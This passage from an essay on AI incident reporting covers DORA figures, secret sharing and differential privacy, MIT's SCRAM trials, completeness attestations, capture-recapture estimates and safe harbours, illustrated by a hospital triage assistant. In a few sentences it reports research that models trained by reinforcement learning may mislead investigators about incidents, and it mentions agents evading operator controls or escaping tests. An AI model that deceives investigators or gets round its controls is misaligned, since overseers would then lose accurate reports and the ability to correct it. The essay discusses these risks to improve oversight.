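The firm reports to its own supervisor. That supervisor must send the details to the three European authorities for banking, insurance and markets and to the European Central Bank, which can alert supervisors elsewhere. The AI laws have no comparable way for a single form to reach every authority concerned.

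The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026) gives the first year's results, the only ones published so far. It covers 3,383 major incidents. About a third affected more than one country, and 8 per cent affected more than ten. About 29 per cent began with a failure at a supplier or another third party, while only 10 per cent involved cybersecurity. A national supervisor could not have seen this pattern from its own country's reports alone.

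The total does not show how many separate failures occurred, because each affected firm files its own report of the same event. A breakdown at a company that serves many small banks can produce dozens of reports. Under certain conditions, DORA lets such a supplier file one combined report for its customers. The supplier of the triage assistant could more simply give every hospital the same reference number for the fault in version 4.3.

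A common template also did not guarantee comparable answers:

- About 15 per cent of the incidents that firms notified had no final report by 5 February 2026, so the authorities left them out of the analysis.
- Some firms entered dates in the field for money they had recovered.
- Almost 40 per cent of the incidents supposedly cost nothing, although firms should count the time their staff spend on an incident.
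- One firm applied the criteria for a major incident differently for a long period and inflated the figures for its whole sector.

The authorities ran only basic checks in the first year and plan automatic ones for 2026. Software can reject a date entered in a field for euros, but it cannot verify that a reported cost of zero is true.

### Adding up losses that nobody reveals

Under DORA, supervisors see each firm's figures. Some companies refuse to show their losses even to a trusted intermediary, because thieves could break into it or its staff could accidentally leak the data, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. If these companies need only a total, they can compute it with secret sharing.

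Suppose three banks have lost €4 million, €7 million and €9 million through AI failures. Each bank splits its figure into three shares. It picks two at random from 0 to 99 and chooses the third so that the last two digits of the sum equal its loss in millions. Bank A, which lost €4 million, picks 61 and 18, so its third share is 25 (61 + 18 + 25 = 104). Each bank keeps one share and privately sends one to each of the others.

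| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum of the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A (loss of 4) | 61 | 18 | 25 | 104 |
| Bank B (loss of 7) | 33 | 90 | 84 | 207 |
| Bank C (loss of 9) | 52 | 40 | 17 | 109 |
| Sum of the column | 146 | 148 | 126 | |
| Last two digits, which the bank announces | 46 | 48 | 26 | |

The announced numbers add up to 120, and the last two digits give the true total of €20 million. Bank A has seen a 33 from B and a 52 from C, but each was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, whatever the bank that sent it had lost. The method works as long as the total is below €100 million. For larger totals, the banks would use a larger range.

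Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) demonstrated a closely related method in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures*. Each pair of banks exchanges random numbers, and each bank adds the numbers it received to its own figure and subtracts the numbers it gave, so the random numbers cancel out in the total. They applied the method to public data on the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. The method needs at least three participants and remains fast with several thousand.

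A bank can mislead its rivals by entering a false figure. If Bank B enters 0 instead of 7, everyone computes a total of 13. Bank B can add its 7 back and learn the true total, while its rivals believe that the industry is safer than it is. Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation cannot guarantee honest figures, but they underestimate this temptation when they argue that banks would gain nothing by lying because nobody sees their numbers. To deter false entries, each bank could sign the shares it sends, and all the banks could keep the shares for a supervisor to compare with each bank's accounts.

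### MIT's trials with real companies

*SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presents a platform that adds up companies' losses from cyberattacks. The platform uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The companies must then combine their secret keys to decrypt the total, and they decrypt nothing else.

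MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments* reports that the first trial covered 50 incidents at seven large companies, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in revenue. *Mind the Gap*, a later paper from the same project by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, puts the number of companies at six. The researchers wanted to know which of nearly 200 standard security measures the companies had in place, and which failures had cost them the most.

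Three kinds of failure each caused total losses of more than $1 million: failing to stop malicious software, letting programs communicate through unauthorised network ports, and managing security logs badly. Every company said it already blocked unauthorised ports, so a survey of security measures would have counted this as a strength. Only the loss figures showed that the blocking was failing somewhere.

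The trial was small and laborious. According to *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), staff typed in the data at computers with no network connection, the platform could only count and add, and one company submitted data in the wrong format. Europe's supervisors could see that dates had been entered in a field meant for money, but nobody can spot outliers in encrypted figures, so the software has to catch errors before the company encrypts its data.

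For *Mind the Gap*, Reynolds and colleagues ran the platform again with 25 American firms that belonged to the same sharing organisation and had combined revenues of $23 billion. The firms rated how fully they had adopted 22 security measures. They also reported incidents from January 2021 to June 2023 that had cost more than $5,000, and named up to five measures that had failed in each. The platform split each incident's cost equally among the failed measures, which is simple but arbitrary, since one failure may have caused nearly all the damage.

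The results let a firm compare itself with its peers. *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (Weitzner, 2024) gives an example for American municipalities, multiplying a 1.6 per cent yearly chance of an incident by an average loss of $157,688. A municipality with average security should therefore expect to lose $2,523 a year, and one whose security is 30 per cent weaker, $11,980.

Hospitals could use the same method to learn their combined override rate for version 4.3 without revealing their individual rates. They would not learn why nurses rejected the advice, because the method produces only a sum.

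### When a total exposes a member

Secret sharing protects the figures during the calculation, but people can still learn about them from the total. If the total is 20 and Bank A lost 4, A knows the other two banks lost 16 between them. If A and B share their figures with each other, they can work out that C lost 9. If B leaves the group and the other figures stay the same, the next total is 13 and everyone knows that B's loss was 7.

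A unanimous result reveals every participant's answer. When MIT announced that every company in its trial claimed to block unauthorised ports, anyone who knew that a company had taken part also knew its answer.

Several totals together can reveal more than any one of them. In the MIT thesis *Advancing SCRAM*, Magrefty treated the platform's published results as equations and limits that the companies' figures had to satisfy, and showed that the results revealed sensitive information about individual companies. Magrefty also concluded that existing privacy methods do not work well for such small groups.

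The best known of these methods is differential privacy, which adds random noise to the total before anyone sees it. In a common version for sums:

average error = largest possible contribution ÷ ε

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If one bank's figure changes, the probability of any particular published result can change by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε is 1. If the banks cap each loss in the calculation at €10 million and set ε to 1, the published total will be wrong by €10 million on average, however many banks take part.

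| Banks, with the same average loss | True total | Average error | Error as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | €20 million | €10 million | 50% |
| 30 | €200 million | €10 million | 5% |
| 300 | €2 billion | €10 million | 0.5% |

The noise makes a total from three banks nearly useless but hardly affects one from 300. Strengthening the protection by lowering ε to 0.1 would raise the average error to €100 million. Protection also weakens each time a bank takes part. After four quarterly totals, each with an ε of 1, the bank's combined ε is 4, and the factor rises from 2.7 to about 55.

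Magrefty proposes two alternatives for small groups. One sorts similar values into clusters and publishes a summary of each. The other turns numbers into yes-or-no questions and adds chance to the answers, a technique called randomised response. In the simplest form, each company secretly tosses a coin. It answers truthfully if the coin lands heads, and otherwise lets a second toss decide its answer. A "yes" may be due to chance, so it doesn't prove anything about the company that gave it. The group can still estimate the true number of "yes" answers because it knows how many chance should have produced. With six companies, however, the estimate from this simple form would typically be off by about two.

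The few companies that build the most advanced models would face the same problem if their own forum published incident totals. If five developers each had up to ten incidents a quarter, noise with an ε of 1 would shift the total by ten on average, so a true total of 15 could easily appear as 5 or 25. Publishing yearly totals would make the noise smaller relative to the total only if the limit stayed at ten per developer. Outsiders would probably learn more from a trusted analyst who read the individual reports and published the lessons without any numbers.

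## Missing and false records, and what makes reporting honest

An analyst can learn only from the reports that companies send, and a company can sign a false report as easily as a true one. If the triage hospital's nurses override the assistant 14 times and the hospital records only four from the start, every signature and hash will still be valid. A register also cannot show events that nobody entered. The IETF's VAP draft, which has no reported use, criticises ordinary logs because they cannot prove that nobody left out an entry. Numbering the entries can expose a later removal, but an event that nobody entered leaves no gap in the numbers.

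### Four ways to lose an incident

An incident can go missing, or end up in the register in a false form, for four different reasons.

| Failure | At the hospital | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the event | One of the 886 other patients goes home ill and seeks help elsewhere | Checks of accepted advice; reports from patients and other clinics |
| Someone noticed it but judged it not reportable | The safety office decides that 14 rejected recommendations harmed nobody | A clearer threshold; a record of the decision |
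| Someone withheld it | Managers fear a lawsuit | Penalties, legal protection, whistleblowers |
| Someone described it wrongly | The record blames a nurse instead of version 4.3 | Comparison with logs and with the supplier's account |

Automatic monitoring misses some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. The study could not count incidents that both people and monitors missed. The signs of a failure are also often spread across organisations. For example, a model's supplier can see what the model advised, and a clinic can see that the patient got worse, but neither can connect the two.

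The second failure can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. California officials said that the July break-in at Hugging Face fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, although OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same words. When nobody has been hurt, whether an incident meets that definition depends partly on whether the model deceived its developer, which nobody can establish without the kind of investigation that a report is supposed to start.

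Companies also exploit unclear rules. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their rules on reporting data breaches, and companies then failed to report breaches in which thieves had taken both the data and the encryption key. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* describes this case and a similar one in the car industry. Rules there were unclear about which documents manufacturers had to hand over, which let them deny defects and give regulators misleading answers. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for a defect it had denied.

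The hospital could make its judgements easier to check by recording them. For example, it might record that its safety office assessed the 14 overrides, which rule the office applied, and that it decided not to report them. A supervisor could then review a sample of these decisions. This would not help with events the hospital withholds deliberately, since it would probably not record a decision to hide them.

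AI systems can themselves give false descriptions of incidents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, can encourage them to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. A company that asks an agent why it broke into a server should therefore record the answer as the agent's output, not as the cause, and treat the log of the agent's commands as better evidence.

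### The completeness attestation

Reilly's draft, which also has no reported use, deals with omissions through a signed statement called a Register Completeness Attestation. In it, the register's operator states which AI systems the register is supposed to cover and how the operator looked for them. The operator should publish a new attestation at least every quarter, and must do so whenever the scope changes. The attestation has six compulsory fields, filled in here with invented details.

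| Field | The hospital's entry | How an outsider could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI systems used in patient care at the main site, however bought | Look for one that is not in the register |
| Discovery method | Monthly checks of invoices, network traffic and login records | Ask for the results of one month's check |
| Discovery period | 1 July to 30 September 2026 | Show that a missing system was in use between those dates |
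| Known gaps | Free chatbots on staff phones | Show that the hospital knew of another gap |
| Systems registered | 12 active systems, up to a named register head | Count the active entries up to that head |
| Attesting role | Head of clinical systems | Ask the person in that role what the checks involved |

Suppose the hospital also uses a program that reads X-rays and has not registered it. Without the attestation, the hospital could say after an accident that the register was only meant for software that advises nurses. With the attestation, anyone who finds an invoice for the X-ray program can show that the hospital's signed claim was wrong. Someone still has to find the invoice, because the attestation doesn't reveal that the program exists and the count of 12 would still match the register.

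A hospital can protect itself by claiming less, either by limiting the scope to one department or by giving its discovery method as "self-declaration only", meaning it registers only the incidents staff happen to mention. Reilly accepts this as a valid answer and advises readers to treat such a register as weak evidence of completeness. That seems right, since requiring a better method would mostly lead hospitals to describe their methods more favorably without improving them.

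The larger limitation is that the attestation counts systems, not incidents. The hospital could register all 12 systems, record no incidents for a year and still sign an accurate attestation. Reilly's draft lacks the second statement the hospital would need for incidents, which would give the number of cases, how staff looked for errors, and how many accepted recommendations they checked again afterwards.

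Another early IETF Internet-Draft, with no reported use, applies a similar idea to AI outputs. A provider publicly declares whether it puts a cryptographic seal on every response. If it declares that it does, anyone who receives a response without a seal knows that something is wrong. This works better than an attestation about incidents could, because the recipient can see that the seal is missing, whereas an unreported incident leaves nobody with anything similar to inspect.

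### Checks from outside

The most useful check is a second record from the other party to the incident. If the hospital reports 14 unsafe recommendations and the supplier reports two, the exchange knows which institutions to contact about the discrepancy. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* argues generally for collecting reports from several parties, who may know of different incidents or confirm each other's accounts. It gives the example of pesticides, for which American farm workers, poison centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all contribute information.

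However, the affected party has to know that an AI system was involved. A patient sent home too early may never learn that software recommended it. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. Developers of models that anyone can download cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain.

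Reilly suggests comparing the register with spending on suppliers, the destinations of network traffic, and the list of applications that staff log in to. These sources mainly reveal unregistered systems, but a bill can also reveal missing cases. If the supplier charges for each patient and bills the hospital for 1,050 cases in a week when the log shows 900, the other 150 need an explanation. A free model that runs on the hospital's own computers produces neither a bill nor outside traffic.

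Auditors can also look for missing records if they start from a source outside the register. An auditor who compares a sample of 50 entries with patients' notes learns whether those entries are accurate. To find missing entries, the auditor should identify patients who came back within three days of being sent home and check whether the register mentions them. Arnold and Llerena think outside auditors would be well placed to establish the facts after an incident such as the July break-in, and GovAI would make independent investigations compulsory for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. An auditor who depends on the company for future work has a reason to go easy on it, so Matias and Zhang call for strong standards on conflicts of interest.

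When a company hides an incident that left no trace elsewhere, an employee may be the only source. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff at AI developers who report serious dangers, but not hospital staff. Salted commitments could help an insider who has a copy of a hidden field and its salt, because anyone could then check the copy against the hospital's commitment. If the hospital never made a record, the insider needs other evidence.

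### Estimating what both sides missed

Two lists of incidents can also give a rough idea of how many are on neither. Suppose developers list 40 incidents, affected parties list 30, and 20 are on both lists. Between them the lists contain 50 different incidents. Developers caught 20 of the 30 that affected parties knew about, or two thirds. If they also caught two thirds of all incidents, then their 40 are two thirds of 60:

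estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

About 10 incidents are therefore missing from both lists. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the other. This is unlikely to hold for AI. Everybody hears about a spectacular break-in, while a slightly wrong piece of advice may escape both the developer and the patient. The following invented figures produce exactly the same lists:

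| Type of incident | True number | Listed by developers | Listed by affected parties | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Quiet | 132 | 22 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | 150 | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Now 100 incidents are missing instead of 10. An exchange that knew how to sort the incidents could apply the formula to the quiet ones alone and get the right answer, 22 × 12 ÷ 2 = 132. But that answer depends on only two matches. One match would give 264, and three would give 88.

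The estimate can also be too high. If hospitals don't report events that they know the supplier has already reported, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. The same happens if the exchange fails to recognise that two reports describe the same event. Missing five of the 20 matches would raise the estimate from 60 to 80.

A shared hash makes matches easy to recognise, but it also shows that the parties have been in contact. The hospital can copy the hash of the supplier's record only if it has received that record, and it may have learned of the incident that way. Each record should therefore state how its sender first learned of the incident. The exchange could then remove from each list the incidents its sender learned about from the other side. Even so, the estimate will probably be too low, because conspicuous incidents tend to reach both lists.

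### Why companies keep quiet

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped that companies and governments would build up a shared collection of incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) says that after eight years this has not happened as hoped, and blames the law for much of it. Suing for damages requires proof of harm, and an incident report describes harm. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand such documents in a process called discovery. Lawyers at AI companies have probably noticed that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits waited on the result.

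A governance event record could make this fear worse, because it is much harder for a company to disown a statement that it signed and a witness dated than to argue about what a hurried email meant. Companies may respond by writing less down, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* warns.

Another worry is that a competitor's sales staff could show the hospital's warning about version 4.3 to every hospital that is choosing a triage assistant. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that say little. The hospital has already suspended its assistant, so its warning mostly protects patients in other hospitals, while the hospital alone bears the legal risk.

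Experts disagree about whether reporting increases legal risk. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says that reports could lead to litigation. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, replies that a good reporting system reduces the risk, because a company can show that it learned from incidents and made improvements. They can both be right, because a record helps a company that reacted promptly but harms one that knew about a fault and didn't fix it, and outsiders most need reports from the second kind of company.

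To get around the problem, McGregor suggests that companies collect incidents internally and have their legal departments turn them into engineering requirements that do not add to the company's liability. The hospital's supplier might tell its engineers that the assistant must never recommend discharge while a test result is abnormal, without recording the 14 patients whose cases led to the rule. This could fix the product quickly, but other suppliers would learn nothing from it, and investigators might later find a rule with no explanation of why it existed.

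### Whether to protect those who report

A safe harbour, a legal promise to limit or rule out the use of a report against whoever made it, would make honest reporting less risky. In a survey cited by *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not order disclosure of the reports. The physicians were only predicting their own behaviour, but the immunity that American regulators offer pilots also suggests that such promises matter. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed liability safe harbours for AI developers in 2024, and GovAI now recommends trial schemes to encourage early and candid reports.

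The US government first relied on pressure but has begun to move in this direction. In October 2026, its AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). By November, the task force was discussing how to get critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). In December, a presidential memo gave federal agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports of cyber threats by easing liability (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*).

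The memo asks agencies to review their policies so they can limit the liability of people and companies that report security flaws or incidents to repair or prevent damage, including incidents that no law requires them to disclose. Companies remain responsible for cleaning up and preventing a recurrence, according to the Korean news report *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026). Like the expiring American law on sharing cyber threats, the memo would probably not help the hospital, because no attack caused its assistant's bad advice.

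The objection to safe harbours is that they can protect negligent suppliers. Suppose the supplier had known for months that version 4.3 ignored abnormal test results. If reporting the fault gave it complete immunity, it could file a report on the day a patient died and leave the family with no claim. The family never agreed to give up compensation so that engineers elsewhere could learn from the fault. The prospect of damages also gives suppliers a reason to test updates before release. Several narrower safe harbours are meant to keep some of that incentive.

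| Design | What the company gains | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nobody can fine or sue it over an event it reports | A careless company can report its way out of trouble |
| Immunity with exceptions | The same, except for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing | The company cannot predict how a court will judge its conduct |
| Ban on using the report | Opponents must prove the facts from other evidence | Victims may not know what to look for |
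| Protection for analysis only | Its discussion of causes stays private, but logs, times and counts do not | It may call facts "analysis", or record fewer facts |
| Refundable deposit | It gets its own money back for reporting in good faith | Someone has to judge good faith without knowing what is missing |

*AI Incident Reporting* (2026), a working paper from the Safe AI for Humanity Foundation, proposes combining the second design with compulsory reporting. IAPS proposed the deposit, which developers would pay when they joined and recover gradually.

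The best fit for governance event records is the kind of protection American hospitals already have for patient safety work, which covers the analysis of an incident but not the facts. Victims need the facts to bring a case, and engineers need to discuss the causes frankly. The design fails if a company avoids recording the facts in the first place, so it also requires another of GovAI's recommendations, that rules should specify what data developers must preserve.

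Insurance could give competitors a reason to look for each other's hidden incidents. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers, that would enforce standards and have members review incidents. If one developer concealed a weakness and later caused a large loss, the others would help pay for it. But with so few large developers, the reviewers would also be the closest rivals of the company under review, and each might go easy on the others in the hope of similar treatment.

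### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

In September 2026, the United States still had no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour by AI models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Hoefer reports that in the October arrangements the White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, while guidance from three federal agencies sets out voluntary practices. The guidance covers agents that take significant uninstructed actions and get past their operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also has a category for near misses.

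Thierer argues that sweeping reporting duties burden companies and can produce information that nobody uses, so he prefers to focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities. McGregor is more sympathetic to wide reporting but thinks governments should start with AI security incidents, because they already know how to collect security data and companies resist it less. Starting there would leave out the hospital's assistant for now.

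The Safe AI for Humanity Foundation, however, argues that voluntary disclosure is bound to fail because companies have strong commercial and legal reasons to under-report. American railways offer some support for this. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for them, modelled on its aviation scheme, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

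Some evidence also suggests that compulsory reporting changes behaviour. A 2023 study by Kesari, again cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found that making companies report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1 per cent. States that closed the loophole for stolen encryption keys had 13.1 per cent fewer complaints about data breaches. These results are encouraging, but many people harmed by AI advice cannot find out that something is wrong and complain, as victims of identity theft often can.

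Most proposals combine mandatory and voluntary reporting but disagree about which incidents must be reported. Jeanmarie would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and leave near misses voluntary. GovAI would also require reports of near misses, and would include incidents during training, testing and internal use. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, add a third channel for reports from the public.

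Jeanmarie's line is easier to enforce. An authority can often discover a death that a company failed to report, and can then punish the company. It will rarely discover that nurses caught 14 mistakes, so a company that ignores a duty to report near misses runs little risk of punishment. The duty could still be useful for the worst near misses, such as an agent that escapes a test and reaches another company's network, because the other company may notice. For other near misses, protection and useful feedback are likely to produce more reports than a duty that authorities can rarely enforce.

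### When readers trust the record too much

Honest reporting can hurt a supplier if buyers misunderstand it. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI triage assistants. One supplier has three verified incidents in its register, and the other has none because it never checks its assistant's advice after release. A buyer who compares only the number of incidents will choose the second. If many buyers do so, the first supplier will learn to stop checking for incidents.

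Reilly advises against labelling a verified register "safe", and similarly warns that the field for a system's level of risk records how the operator classified the system under a named scheme, not how dangerous it is. The hospital's record could carry a notice: "Signed by the hospital. Unchanged since 9 November. Nobody outside has checked the count." Such notices are easy to add and worth having, but a supplier can still print "independently verified" in a brochure, and few readers will ask what the witness verified.

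Buyers would be safer if every incident count came with the number of cases and a description of how the supplier looked for errors. In the example, the second supplier would have to report "no incidents; no checks after release". A supplier could still exaggerate its checks, so the buyer should ask for the results of a few of them.

### When managers judge staff by their overrides

Managers can also use override records to watch staff. If one nurse made nine of the 14 overrides, a manager might conclude that this nurse is slow, stubborn or unusually careful. Once nurses know that managers count overrides, those who fear criticism will accept more bad advice and those who hope for praise may reject good advice, so the count will no longer measure how well the assistant performs.

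Reilly's draft bans linking AI use to identifiable employees, and software must not provide any field or extension that allows it. An organisation that needs to monitor individuals must meet separate duties of notice, legal justification and proportionality, and may not use the register to do so. But the draft controls only what goes into the register. The hospital still needs detailed logs to investigate errors, and a manager with the staff rota could match a pseudonym to a nurse in minutes.

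The hospital should therefore give the key that links pseudonyms to names to its patient safety team, and keep it from the managers who decide on pay and promotion. It could promise in staff contracts not to use overrides in appraisals, and record each use of the key in the register so that staff representatives can check who used it. The hospital would need an exception for serious misconduct, which a hostile manager could try to apply too broadly. Managers might also not learn that a nurse needs training, but the safety team could speak to that nurse directly without passing on the figures.
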